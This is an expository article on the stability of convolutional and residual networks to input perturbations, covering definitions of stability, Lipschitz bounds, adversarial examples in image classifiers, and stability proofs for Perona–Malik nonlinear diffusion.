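# Stability of neural networks to input perturbations: guarantees from classical denoising and their transfer to residual networks

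## What stability means, and why it is hard to establish for convolutional networks

A convolutional neural network turns one array of numbers, such as an image, into another, such as a cleaner image or a list of scores for possible labels. It applies a long sequence of simple operations, whose weights it learns from examples. The network is stable to the extent that a small change to its input, called an *input perturbation*, changes its output only slightly. Input perturbations include both random noise from a camera sensor and patterns that an adversary computes.

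For most trained networks nobody can say how far a given input perturbation may move the output. Alt, Weickert and Peter (2020), in *Translating Diffusion, Wavelets, and Regularisation into Residual Networks*, call the stability of convolutional networks "poorly understood", and they look for help in three older families of methods for removing noise. Nonlinear diffusion smooths a signal in many small steps and holds back where the signal is steep, so that edges survive. Wavelet shrinkage describes the signal in terms of small localised waves and reduces the coefficients in that description. Variational regularisation selects the signal that minimises an energy, which grows both with roughness and with distance from the data. (Diffusion in this sense is a filter that smooths a signal one already has. It is not the generative diffusion model that produces pictures from random noise.)

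All three families have stability proofs. One step of each also has the form of a block in a residual network, a popular type of convolutional network, which offers a way to transfer the proofs to these networks. How useful a transferred proof is depends on which property it establishes, because the literature uses "stability" for at least five different properties. For example, a bounded output can still change sharply when the input changes slightly.

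### Signals, filters and residual blocks

A signal is a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_N)$, for example the brightness values along one row of an image. Noise is random error in those numbers. A norm measures the size of a signal. The Euclidean norm is $\|x\|_2 = \sqrt{x_1^2 + \dots + x_N^2}$, and the maximum norm $\|x\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value among the $x_i$. The distance between two signals is the norm of their difference, using the Euclidean norm unless stated otherwise.

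A convolution replaces each sample with a weighted sum of the samples around it, using the same weights, called the filter, at every position. Weighted sums are linear, so a convolution is equivalent to multiplying the signal by a matrix $W$. An activation function takes a single number, and the network applies it to each sample separately. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Without activation functions, a chain of convolutions would be a single linear map.

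A residual block combines these parts. From an input signal $f$ it computes the output

$$u = \sigma_2\big(f + W_2\,\sigma_1(W_1 f + b_1) + b_2\big),$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are convolution matrices, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are activation functions, and the bias vectors $b_1$ and $b_2$ shift their arguments. From the inside out, the block filters the signal, shifts it, applies the inner activation, filters and shifts again, and then adds the result to the original $f$ before the outer activation. So the block computes a correction and adds it to its own input. Engineers call the direct path for $f$ a skip connection. It makes networks with very many layers much easier to train, and a residual network is simply a long chain of such blocks.

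### Five meanings of stability

Let $F$ map a signal $x$ to a signal $F(x)$ of the same length. $F$ may be one step of a filter, one block of a network, or a whole network.

- Range stability: every output value lies between the smallest and the largest input value. This is the maximum-minimum principle, and the diffusion literature calls it $L^\infty$ stability.
- Norm stability: the Euclidean norm does not grow, $\|F(x)\|_2 \le \|x\|_2$. In a chain of steps, this has to hold from each step to the next.
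- Sign stability: the output has no more sign changes than the input. A sign change is a place where neighbouring samples, ignoring zeros, have opposite signs, so a sign-stable filter cannot add oscillations around zero.
- Well-posedness: a solution exists, there is only one, and it depends continuously on the input.
- Nonexpansiveness: two inputs never end up further apart than they began, $\|F(x) - F(y)\|_2 \le \|x - y\|_2$ for all $x$ and $y$.

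The definitions of range and sign stability follow Alt and colleagues (2020). Norm stability and well-posedness appear in *Translating Numerical Concepts for PDEs into Neural Architectures* (Alt, Peter and colleagues, 2021), and nonexpansiveness is the central notion of *Designing Stable Neural Networks using Convex Analysis and ODEs* (Sherry, Celledoni and colleagues, 2023).

Nonexpansiveness is a special case of a more general measure. The *Lipschitz constant* of $F$ is the smallest number $L$ for which

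$$\|F(x) - F(y)\|_2 \le L\,\|x - y\|_2 \quad \text{for all } x, y,$$

or in words, the largest factor by which $F$ can stretch the distance between two inputs. A nonexpansive map has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and many authors call it 1-Lipschitz. (Some authors, Sherry and colleagues among them, use "Lipschitz constant" for any $L$ that satisfies the inequality. Here it always means the smallest one, and anything larger is an upper bound.) For a matrix the corresponding quantity is the *spectral norm* $\|W\|_2$, the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector in Euclidean length. The filter that averages two neighbouring samples has a spectral norm of at most 1. The filter that subtracts them comes close to 2, because it roughly doubles a long signal that alternates between $1$ and $-1$.

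Range, norm and sign stability compare an output with its own input, while well-posedness and nonexpansiveness compare the outputs for two different inputs. Of the latter two, only nonexpansiveness bounds the distance between the outputs by the distance between the inputs. Well-posedness guarantees continuity, but a continuous function can be arbitrarily steep.

Even together, the three one-input properties do not limit how far the output can move when the input changes slightly. For example, suppose a filter returns a signal unchanged if its largest value is at least 0.5, and otherwise replaces every sample with the mean. Its output never leaves the range of the input, its norm never grows, and it never adds a sign change. The filter leaves the two-sample signal $(0, 0.5)$ unchanged but turns $(0, 0.499)$ into $(0.2495, 0.2495)$. The inputs are 0.001 apart and the outputs about 0.35 apart,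 and the ratio of output distance to input distance grows without bound as 0.499 is moved closer to 0.5.

The one-input properties do not all imply one another. A map that sends $(0, 1)$ to $(1, 1)$ keeps that signal within its original range but increases its norm from 1 to about 1.41. Doubling every signal preserves signs but breaks both range and norm stability.

### Where norm stability and nonexpansiveness part company

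For linear maps, the two notions coincide. If $F(x) = Ax$ for a matrix $A$, then $F(x) - F(y) = A(x - y)$. So if $A$ never increases the norm of an input, it never increases the norm of a difference between inputs either, and both properties are equivalent to $\|A\|_2 \le 1$. This is probably why the distinction is easy to miss for anyone who learned about stability from linear filters.

With nonlinear maps the argument fails at its first step, because the difference of two outputs is no longer the output for the difference. Take the function of one variable

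$$F(x) = x \sin^2(50x).$$

The factor $\sin^2(50x)$ lies between 0 and 1, so $|F(x)| \le |x|$ everywhere and $F$ is norm stable. One could apply it a thousand times in a row and the numbers would never grow. Its derivative, however, is

$$F'(x) = \sin^2(50x) + 50x \sin(100x),$$

and near $x = 1$ this reaches values of about 50 (at $x \approx 1.021$ it is 51.5). Between $x \approx 1.005$ and $x \approx 1.037$ the function climbs from 0 to 1.037. Two inputs 0.031 apart therefore end up 1.037 apart, 33 times as far. The slope keeps growing with $x$, so over the whole real line $F$ has no finite Lipschitz constant. It is nevertheless continuous, and if one applies it to each sample of a signal it is sign stable too, since $F(x)$ never has the opposite sign to $x$.

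Nonexpansiveness does not guarantee norm stability either. The map $x \mapsto x + 1$ is nonexpansive because it preserves all distances, but it makes positive numbers larger. Biases in a network add constants in the same way. If a nonexpansive map sends the zero signal to itself, though, setting $y = 0$ in the definition gives norm stability.

### Adversarial examples

Stability became an urgent matter for neural networks in 2013, when researchers discovered that deliberate changes to an input could make a network misclassify it. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with known Lipschitz bounds, traces the discovery to two groups that worked independently. Biggio and colleagues, who came from computer security, showed that an attacker could evade support vector machines and neural networks by maliciously changing the input. *Intriguing properties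 of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term *adversarial example* for an input with a barely perceptible change that makes the network choose the wrong label.

Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change $r$ to an image $x$ that would make the network give it a chosen wrong label, while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine that penalised both the size of $r$ and the network's error in predicting the chosen label. They report that this worked for every sample on every network they studied, including AlexNet, a convolutional image classifier from 2012, where the average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065.

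In the paper's tests, chosen perturbations did far more damage than stronger random noise. One network, with two hidden layers of 100 units each, classified all its training images of handwritten digits (the MNIST data set) correctly. Chosen perturbations with an average strength of 0.058 per pixel reduced its accuracy on those images to zero. Gaussian noise of strength 0.1 caused no errors, and even at 0.3 the error rate was only 5%. The MNIST networks in these tests were not convolutional, and for AlexNet the paper gives examples rather than error rates, but later work leaves little doubt that convolutional networks share the weakness.

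Perturbations made for one network could also fool another with different weights. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the MNIST training set and scaled the perturbations made for one of them up to a strength of 0.1. These fooled the other network on 43% of test images, while random noise of the same strength fooled it on 2.7%.

So a test with random noise doesn't measure the worst case. Brau and colleagues describe adversarial perturbations as taking little computation to find but rarely occurring by chance, unless their magnitude is large. They also report that many of the defences proposed afterwards withstood the attacks of their day but weakened against better-tuned ones. Because a failed attack doesn't rule out a successful one, excluding all perturbations up to a given size requires a proof. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, point out that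 attacks give an upper bound on a classifier's true robust accuracy and proofs give a lower bound.

### The product bound, and why it is loose

An upper bound on the Lipschitz constant would be such a proof, and we can always find one for a standard feed-forward network. If $F$ has Lipschitz constant $L_1$ and $G$ has $L_2$, then applying one after the other stretches distances by at most a factor of $L_1 L_2$. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants therefore bounds that of the whole network, using the spectral norm for each convolution and 1 for ReLU and max-pooling (which keeps the largest value in each neighbourhood).

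Szegedy and colleagues computed the factors for AlexNet. The bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected layers. Their product is about 790,000, leaving aside the normalisation layers. The bound therefore allows an input perturbation of size 0.001 to move the output by up to about 790. Szegedy and colleagues noted that small bounds would rule out adversarial examples, but large bounds do not show that they exist.

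The product bound is too large for several reasons. The simplest is that layers can cancel. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two ReLU units in a row, $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(1000x)$ and $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(-1000y)$. The product bound is $10^6$, but $y$ is never negative, so $z$ is always zero and the true Lipschitz constant is 0.

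The true constant also depends on the biases, which the product bound ignores. For the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the product bound is 2 whatever the value of $b$, but the true constant is 0 when $b = 0$, because the two terms cancel everywhere, and 1 when $b = 1$. Kuang and colleagues prove more generally that, for networks with one hidden layer of $d$ units, the bound can grow in proportion to $d$ while the true constant ranges from zero up to the same order. Where it falls in that range depends only on the biases, which determine whether the units reach their steepest slopes at the same input or at different ones.

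The product bound also depends on how the network's weights are scaled. Dividing all weights going into a ReLU unit by 1,000 and multiplying those coming out by 1,000 leaves the function unchanged, but can raise the bound by a factor of up to about 1,000. Every ReLU network therefore has exact equivalents with arbitrarily large product bounds.

In deep networks, the product is probably too large mainly because the layers are misaligned. It is exact only if each layer's most stretched output direction lines up with the direction that the next layer stretches most. In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Scaman and Virmaux (2018) analysed an idealised case in which every layer has one dominant direction and these directions are random. Each activation layer then reduces the achievable stretch by a factor of about $\pi$, so for five linear layers the product is too large by a factor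 of about $\pi^4$, or roughly 100. They present this as the best improvement one can hope for, not as a prediction for trained networks, whose layers have several strong directions and are not independent.

Some of the slack in the bound comes from using the wrong constant for an activation function. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) note in their survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that Scaman and Virmaux put the Lipschitz constant of the sigmoid at 1, when it is $\tfrac14$. In a network with nine sigmoid layers, correcting this lowers the bound by a factor of $4^9$, or about 262,000.

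### Why nobody simply computes the exact constant

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for ReLU networks with two linear layers, so no algorithm can do it for every such network in time polynomial in the network's size unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect.

The difficulty comes from the number of patterns in which ReLU units can be on, with slope 1, or off, with slope 0. For each pattern the network is linear, with the matrix $M_2\,\mathrm{diag}(s)\,M_1$, where $s$ is a list of zeros and ones. The Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm over all patterns that some input produces. With 20 hidden units there are about a million patterns, few enough for a computer to try them all, but with 100 there are about $10^{30}$. Scaman and Virmaux proved that the search is NP-hard in general. They chose $M_1$ and $M_2$ so that it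 becomes the problem of maximising a convex quadratic function over a hypercube, which was already known to be NP-hard. In a related result, which Brau and colleagues cite, Katz and colleagues showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether any perturbation up to a given size changes the label that a ReLU network assigns.

This hardness concerns the worst case over all networks. One can still build networks so that their constant is known, and some methods may give a tighter upper bound than the product with a tolerable amount of computation.

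The leading methods of the latter kind use semidefinite programming, a type of optimisation over matrices. They exploit the fact that the slope of a monotone activation such as ReLU lies between 0 and 1. For the difference $\sigma(3x) - \sigma(2x)$, a bound that allowed slopes of either sign would give $3 + 2 = 5$. If the slope of $\sigma$ cannot be negative, the two terms cannot both increase or both decrease, and the bound falls to 3. LipSDP (2019) writes this restriction for all units at once as a matrix inequality and finds the smallest $L$ that satisfies it. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) states the LipSDP theorem only for diagonal multiplier matrices, because other researchers had found counterexamples to the original version with full matrices.

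One can also settle for a bound that holds only near one particular input. Local bounds can be much tighter, but Kuang and colleagues observe that the usual technique for computing them, which tracks the range of each unit through the layers, becomes uninformative once the region is large.

### How far apart the known bounds lie

Every provable method gives an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, while measurements give a lower bound. If the outputs for two inputs are $c$ times as far apart as the inputs themselves, the constant is at least $c$. For trained networks of realistic depth, the gap between the upper and lower bounds is very wide.

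Most recent figures bound the Lipschitz constant from only one side. For a ReLU network with three layers of width 100, trained on MNIST, Kuang and colleagues obtained a product bound of 26.78. Optimally rescaling the units, which leaves the function unchanged, lowered the bound to 21.94 in 31 seconds. A semidefinite method lowered it to 17.88 in just under five minutes, so rescaling alone achieved more than half of the total improvement. Because all three numbers are upper bounds, their closeness shows only that the methods roughly agree on a small network. Kuang and colleagues also cite measurements from 2018 and 2019 of how loose the product bound is in general, which range from a factor of about $10^2$ to more than $10^{20}$.

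Slopes measured between sampled inputs give lower bounds on a network's Lipschitz constant. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), training penalised a network whenever such a slope exceeded a target of 0.032. After training, the mean slope over sampled pairs was 0.028 on MNIST and 0.081 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The CIFAR-10 mean was 2.5 times the target. The MNIST mean was below the target, but 25% of the sampled pairs still exceeded it, compared with 95% on CIFAR-10. A single violation proves that the Lipschitz constant exceeds the target, and no number of samples can establish an upper bound.

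One has to go back to Scaman and Virmaux for both upper and lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant of the same convolutional networks. They trained networks of increasing depth on MNIST and computed two upper bounds, the product bound and a refined bound that accounts for misalignment between successive layers. They also computed a lower bound from a randomised search for inputs where the network's output changes fastest.

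| Layers | Product bound | Refined upper bound | Measured lower bound | Refined upper ÷ lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 174 | 86 | 25.5 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 790 | 335 | 22.2 | 15 |
| 7 | 12,141 | 3,629 | 43.6 | 83 |
| 10 | 4,500,000 | 820,000 | 107.8 | 7,600 |

The interval is narrow enough to be useful with four layers, but with ten the constant could be anywhere from about 100 to nearly a million. For AlexNet, using their own weights, Scaman and Virmaux found a product bound of $3.62 \times 10^7$ and a refined bound of $5.45 \times 10^6$, and they left open whether either was close to the true constant.

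In a companion experiment, Scaman and Virmaux used networks with only two input variables, so they could search a fine grid of inputs and get very close to the true constant. For ten layers it was about 17. The randomised search had found 5.8, too low by a factor of 3, while the refined bound was 2,463 and the product bound 19,248. Nearly the whole gap between the lower and upper bounds therefore came from the upper bounds being too high. The same seems likely for the convolutional networks, though a search may well miss more with hundreds of input variables than with two.

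Kuang and colleagues argue, unusually, that the product bound owes its bad reputation to networks that were trained without any constraint and measured afterwards. In their view, if training limits the product, optimisation favours a smaller gap between the product and the network's true Lipschitz constant. They report that this constraint, with a suitable activation function, gives better results than several more elaborate methods. This fits the broader pattern that limiting a Lipschitz constant during training is far easier than determining it afterwards.

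### The residual bound

Building it in is harder for residual networks than for plain ones, because of the skip connection. When one adds two functions, their Lipschitz constants add as well, at worst. The bare input has constant 1. If the correction has constant $\varepsilon$, the best general bound for the block (with no outer activation) is $1 + \varepsilon$, and for a chain of $K$ blocks it is

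$$(1 + \varepsilon)^K.$$

Sherry and colleagues use this formula to explain why limiting the size of the weights is not enough to keep an ordinary residual network stable. If each correction is mild, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is $1.1^{50} \approx 117$ for a network with $K = 50$ blocks and nearly 13,800 for one with 100. Keeping the bound below 2 over 50 blocks would require $\varepsilon$ below about 0.014, which severely restricts what each block can compute.

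Unlike some of the slack above, this growth can actually occur. If every block adds one tenth of its input, $x \mapsto x + 0.1x$, then 50 blocks multiply all distances by exactly $1.1^{50}$, or about 117. If every block instead *subtracts* one tenth, $x \mapsto x - 0.1x$, the general bound is still 117 because the corrections are just as large, but the true factor is $0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$. A useful stability proof for residual networks therefore has to use some information about the direction of the correction, and nothing in an ordinary trained block fixes that direction.

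### Denoising as the test case

Stability is part of the task in denoising. Noise is an input perturbation, and Alt and colleagues argued in 2020 that it should not substantially change the denoised output. Two recordings of the same 256-sample signal, each with independent noise of standard deviation 0.1, lie about $0.1 \times \sqrt{512} \approx 2.3$ apart. A good denoiser should return nearly the same clean signal from both, so its outputs for this pair must be closer together than the inputs.

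Classification conflicts with stability because the label has to change abruptly somewhere between the pictures of cats and the pictures of dogs. As Brau and colleagues remark, no classifier with more than one label can therefore be Lipschitz in the strict sense; only the scores behind the label can. A denoiser has no such boundaries. Its output is also a signal of the same length and on the same scale as its input, as the definitions of range, norm and sign stability require. A classifier's output might be a list of ten class scores, and it would make little sense to ask whether those stay within the brightness range of a photograph.

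Stability also matters in practice for plug-and-play methods, which reconstruct images from data such as blurred pictures or tomography measurements. These methods repeat two steps, first adjusting the estimate to fit the measurements better and then applying a denoiser to it. Sherry and colleagues point out that this loop can diverge if nothing restricts the denoiser, but converges if the denoiser satisfies suitable Lipschitz conditions.

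Good average performance does not establish stability. Two noisy recordings are a random pair of inputs, and the experiments of 2013 showed that random pairs reveal little about the worst pair. A proof of stability has to cover every input, and the classical denoising methods have proofs that do. Alt and colleagues therefore build network blocks from those methods instead of trying to analyse a finished network with millions of weights. They keep the setting as simple as they can, with one-dimensional signals, fixed filters and no experiments. They start with nonlinear diffusion because they use it to reach the other two methods.

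## Nonlinear diffusion and its stability proofs

Diffusion evens out differences in concentration, as when a drop of ink spreads through water. A diffusion filter treats the brightness of a signal as a concentration and lets it flow from brighter places to darker ones. Weickert (1998), in *Anisotropic Diffusion in Image Processing*, derives the governing equation from two physical laws. Let $u(x,t)$ be the brightness at position $x$ after smoothing for a time $t$. By Fick's law the flow runs downhill in proportion to the slope, $j = -g\,\partial_x u$, where the factor $g \ge 0$ is the *diffusivity*. By the continuity equation, $\partial_t u = -\partial_x j$, the flow moves brightness around without creating or destroying any. Together they give

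$$\partial_t u = \partial_x\big(g\,\partial_x u\big).$$

The process starts from the noisy signal, $u(x,0) = f(x)$. Nothing flows across the two ends, so the mean brightness stays the same. The time $t$ is a filter parameter, and a larger $t$ gives more smoothing.

If $g$ is 1 everywhere, the equation is linear, and its solution at time $t$ is $f$ blurred with a Gaussian of standard deviation $\sqrt{2t}$. This removes noise but blurs edges just as readily.

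### The Perona–Malik equation

In 1987 Perona and Malik proposed making the diffusivity depend on the slope of the signal as it evolves:

$$\partial_t u = \partial_x\big(g(\partial_x u)\,\partial_x u\big), \qquad g(r) = \frac{1}{1 + r^2/\lambda^2}.$$

The *contrast parameter* $\lambda$ sets the slope at which the filter begins to treat a change in brightness as an edge. At a slope of $\lambda/10$ the diffusivity is 0.99, so small ripples diffuse almost freely. It falls to 0.5 at slope $\lambda$ and to about 0.01 at $10\lambda$. The right $\lambda$ depends on the signal, and a common choice is a quantile of the slopes in the data. Weickert describes the early experiments as visually very impressive. Edges stayed stable for a very long time, and edge detection based on the filter clearly outperformed the Canny detector, a standard linear method.

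Slow diffusion at edges is only part of the reason. The flow at slope $r$ has the size $\Phi(r) = g(r)\,r$, the *flux function*, and the chain rule turns the equation into

$$\partial_t u = \Phi'(\partial_x u)\,\partial_{xx} u, \qquad \Phi'(r) = \frac{1 - r^2/\lambda^2}{(1 + r^2/\lambda^2)^2}.$$

The flux rises with the slope up to $r = \lambda$, where it reaches $\lambda/2$, and then falls. The factor $\Phi'$ is therefore positive below $\lambda$, where the equation smooths, and negative above $\lambda$, where the equation sharpens because it behaves like diffusion run backwards in time.

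To see how edges sharpen, let $p = \partial_x u$ be the slope of a rising edge. Differentiating the equation gives $\partial_t p = \Phi'(p)\,\partial_{xx}p + \Phi''(p)\,(\partial_x p)^2$. At the steepest point of the edge, $\partial_x p = 0$ and $\partial_{xx}p \le 0$, so only the first term remains. If $p > \lambda$, both factors of that term are zero or negative, so the slope there cannot decrease. This backward behaviour arises because the flux decreases as the slope grows, even though the diffusivity never becomes negative.

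Not every decreasing diffusivity sharpens edges. The Charbonnier diffusivity, $g(r) = 1/\sqrt{1 + r^2/\lambda^2}$, looks similar on a graph, but Alt-Veit (2022) shows in *Connecting Mathematical Models for Image Processing and Neural Networks* that its flux function $\Phi$ increases everywhere, so it slows diffusion at edges without sharpening them. Only some of the stability proofs below depend on whether $\Phi$ is monotone.

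### The explicit scheme

A computer stores samples $u_i$ at a spacing $h$, the grid size, and advances time in steps of length $\tau$. Replacing the derivatives with differences gives

$$u_i^{k+1} = u_i^k + \frac{\tau}{h}\big(\Phi(s_i^k) - \Phi(s_{i-1}^k)\big), \qquad s_i^k = \frac{u_{i+1}^k - u_i^k}{h},$$

where $k$ counts the steps and $s_i^k$ is the slope between samples $i$ and $i+1$. At the first and last samples one drops the term for the missing neighbour. The scheme is *explicit* because only old values appear on the right, so each step is a direct calculation with no equations to solve. (It also adds a correction to its own input, as a residual block does.)

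The price is a limit on $\tau$. Let $g_{\max}$ be the largest value of the diffusivity, which is 1 for both examples above. Alt and colleagues give the condition for range stability as

$$\tau \le \frac{h^2}{2\,g_{\max}}.$$

With $h = 1$ and $g_{\max} = 1$, smoothing up to time 10 takes at least 20 steps. Halving $h$ quadruples this minimum.

### Why the values stay in range

The proof rewrites one step as a weighted mean. Let

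$$a_i = \frac{\tau}{h^2}\, g(s_i^k)$$

be the strength of the exchange between samples $i$ and $i+1$. Since $\Phi(r) = g(r)\,r$, the scheme becomes

$$u_i^{k+1} = a_{i-1}\,u_{i-1}^k + (1 - a_{i-1} - a_i)\,u_i^k + a_i\,u_{i+1}^k.$$

The three weights add up to 1. The outer two cannot be negative because $g$ is never negative. The middle weight is also nonnegative if $\tau \le h^2/(2g_{\max})$, because each $a$ is then at most $\tau g_{\max}/h^2 \le \tfrac12$, so $a_{i-1} + a_i \le 1$.

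With nonnegative weights that add up to 1, $u_i^{k+1}$ is a weighted mean of three old values, so it lies between the smallest and the largest of them. The end samples have only one neighbour, and the same argument works with two weights. These bounds hold at every position and step, so no value ever leaves the range of the original signal.

The filter is nonlinear because its weights change with the signal, but the proof doesn't compare the weights for two signals. It also doesn't use the shape of $\Phi$, so every sample stays in range however much backward diffusion sharpens an edge.

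The same weights give norm stability. The square of a weighted mean is at most the weighted mean of the squares, so

$$\big(u_i^{k+1}\big)^2 \le a_{i-1}\big(u_{i-1}^k\big)^2 + (1 - a_{i-1} - a_i)\big(u_i^k\big)^2 + a_i\big(u_{i+1}^k\big)^2.$$

When we add these inequalities over all $i$, each old square $(u_j^k)^2$ appears in its own inequality and in those of its two neighbours. Its weights again add up to 1, because the weight between samples $j$ and $j+1$ is the same in both directions. The sum of squares, and hence the Euclidean norm, therefore cannot grow.

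The signal $(0, 0, 10, 0, 0)$, a single spike, illustrates the effect of the limit, which is $\tau = \tfrac12$ when $g = 1$ and $h = 1$.

| Step size | After one step | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| $\tau = 1/4$ | $(0,\ 2.5,\ 5,\ 2.5,\ 0)$ | the peak falls to 5 and spreads |
| $\tau = 1/2$ | $(0,\ 5,\ 0,\ 5,\ 0)$ | in range, but one peak has become two |
| $\tau = 1$ | $(0,\ 10,\ -10,\ 10,\ 0)$ | the centre leaves the range |

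A second step at $\tau = 1$ produces $(10, -20, 30, -20, 10)$, and the oscillation keeps growing. With the Perona–Malik diffusivity and $\lambda = 1$, the spike counts as an edge and its diffusivity is $1/101$, so even a step of $\tau = \tfrac12$ lowers the peak only from 10 to about 9.9.

Perona–Malik filters do not tolerate steps $\tau$ above $h^2/2$. A spike of height $q$ on a zero background becomes $q\,\big(1 - 2\tau g(q/h)/h^2\big)$, and the diffusivity $g$ approaches 1 as $q$ shrinks, so any larger $\tau$ makes a small enough spike negative. Mrázek, Weickert and Steidl (2005), in *Diffusion-Inspired Shrinkage Functions and Stability Results for Wavelet Denoising*, use such spikes to show that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

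### Why half the step prevents new oscillations

The split peak at $\tau = \tfrac12$ is range stable and norm stable, but it is not denoised. We can detect this fault by shifting the signal by a constant and counting sign changes before and after the step. Adding a constant before a diffusion step has the same effect as adding it afterwards, since the scheme uses only differences. Subtracting 2 from the spike gives $(-2, -2, 8, -2, -2)$, which has two sign changes, and one step at $\tau = \tfrac12$ turns it into $(-2, 3, -2, 3, -2)$, which has four.

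Mrázek and colleagues proved that the scheme is sign stable under the stricter limit

$$\tau \le \frac{h^2}{4\,g_{\max}}.$$

The result was derived for wavelets and carried over to diffusion, but the argument is just as easy to follow in terms of the weights. One step is $u^{k+1} = Q\,u^k$, where row $i$ of $Q$ contains the weights for sample $i$. The matrix is symmetric, and its only nonzero entries are on the diagonal and directly beside it.

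1. Under the stricter limit each $a_i$ is at most $\tfrac14$. The off-diagonal entries in a row add up to at most $\tfrac12$, and the diagonal entry is at least $\tfrac12$.
2. By Gershgorin's theorem, no eigenvalue of $Q$ can be smaller than the least value, over all rows, of the diagonal entry minus the sum of the others. So all the eigenvalues are at least zero.
3. A symmetric matrix of this banded form, with no negative eigenvalues and no negative entries beside the diagonal, is *totally positive*, which means that the determinants of all its square submatrices are nonnegative.
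4. Schoenberg proved in 1930 that multiplying a signal by a totally positive matrix never increases the number of sign changes.

Some signals require a stricter limit on $\tau$ than the spike, which does not split until $\tau$ exceeds $\tfrac13$ when $g = 1$ and $h = 1$. At $\tau = 0.3$, the signal $(0, 2, -3, 3, -2, 0)$, which has three sign changes, becomes $(0.6, -0.1, 0.3, -0.3, 0.1, -0.6)$, which has five. At $\tau = 0.25$, the result still has three.

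Sign stability means that the number of crossings cannot increase at any brightness level, not only zero, because one can first shift the signal by any constant. These levels include the original maximum and minimum, so Mrázek and colleagues conclude that sign stability implies range stability.

### From the grid to the continuous equation

Well-posedness seems to be the easiest property to establish for the explicit scheme. A solution exists and is unique because the scheme computes it, and it depends continuously on the input because $g$ is continuous. But the grid is determined by the camera or scanner, and ideally the guarantee would still hold as the grid becomes finer. Whether it does depends on the original equation, in which both space and time are continuous. The intermediate *space-discrete* version (Weickert calls it semidiscrete) samples space on a grid but keeps time continuous.

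| Version | Well-posed? | Range stable? | Largest growth of the distance between two solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous, rising flux (such as Charbonnier) | yes | yes | factor 1 |
| Continuous Perona–Malik | no, if slopes exceed $\lambda$ | only while a smooth solution exists | no finite bound |
| Continuous, with pre-smoothing | yes | yes | finite, possibly enormous |
| Space-discrete Perona–Malik | yes | yes | factor $e^{t/(2h^2)}$ |
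| Explicit Perona–Malik scheme | yes | yes, if $\tau \le h^2/2$ | finite for any fixed number of steps |

Range stability carries over to the continuous equation with little trouble, provided there is a solution to apply it to. Let $b$ be the largest value of $f$, and let $E(t) = \tfrac12\int \max(u - b, 0)^2\,dx$ measure by how much $u$ exceeds it. Differentiating $E$, inserting the diffusion equation and integrating by parts gives

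$$\frac{dE}{dt} = -\int_{u > b} g\,(\partial_x u)^2\,dx \le 0.$$

$E$ starts at zero, cannot increase and cannot be negative, so it stays at zero and $u$ never exceeds $b$. Applying the same argument to $-u$ gives the lower bound. Weickert's proof is a more careful version of this argument, and again it needs only $g \ge 0$.

### Why the Perona–Malik equation is ill-posed

For two solutions $u$ and $v$ of the same equation, a similar calculation gives

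$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\frac12\int (u - v)^2\,dx = -\int \big(\Phi(\partial_x u) - \Phi(\partial_x v)\big)\big(\partial_x u - \partial_x v\big)\,dx.$$

If $\Phi$ never decreases, the two brackets never have opposite signs, so the distance between the solutions cannot grow and the filter is nonexpansive. Charbonnier diffusion meets this condition. The Perona–Malik flux decreases for gradients larger than $\lambda$, so the product of the brackets can be negative there and the solutions can move apart. Weickert examines three standard theories for proving well-posedness and finds that each requires a monotonicity condition that the Perona–Malik equation violates.

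The growth of small ripples shows that the missing proof reflects a real instability. The most negative value of $\Phi'$ is $-\tfrac18$, at a slope of $\sqrt3\,\lambda$. On a long ramp with that slope, a small ripple $\sin(\omega x)$ initially grows like $e^{\omega^2 t/8}$. At that rate, the ripple grows by time 1 by a factor of about 270,000 for $\omega = 10$, and by a factor with more than 500 digits for $\omega = 100$. A continuous signal can contain arbitrarily fine ripples, so no single constant bounds the growth of all of them.

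Weickert collects what mathematicians had established by the late 1990s:

- Höllig constructed a related forward–backward diffusion equation with infinitely many solutions for the same starting signal. It was not the Perona–Malik equation itself, but it made people pessimistic.
- Kawohl and Kutev proved that the Perona–Malik equation has no continuously differentiable solution for all time if the starting signal is steep enough to involve backward diffusion. If such solutions exist for a short time, they are unique and stay in range.
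- You and colleagues studied the energy that the equation decreases. It has infinitely many global minima, packed so densely that slightly different starting images may end up in different ones.

Later work kept the equation but changed the definition of a solution. *Semi-group theory for the Perona–Malik equation* (Kichenassamy, 2007) uses signals with jumps at fixed positions, and the flow lowers these jumps instead of smoothing them. Another approach solves the equation on finer and finer grids and defines a solution as any limit of the results. *Monotonicity properties of limits of solutions to the semidiscrete scheme* (Gobbino and Picenni, 2024) gives a pathological example for this approach. The starting signals converge in a strong sense, but at later times basic quantities such as the maximum do not converge to those of the limit.

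### Pre-smoothing

Catté, Lions, Morel and Coll proposed the best-known remedy, which is to measure the slope on a blurred copy of the signal:

$$\partial_t u = \partial_x\big(g(\partial_x u_\sigma)\,\partial_x u\big), \qquad u_\sigma = K_\sigma * u.$$

Here $K_\sigma * u$ denotes the convolution of $u$ with a Gaussian of standard deviation $\sigma$. Only the diffusivity uses this blurred copy, and the diffusion still acts on $u$. They proved that a unique, smooth solution exists for any $\sigma > 0$.

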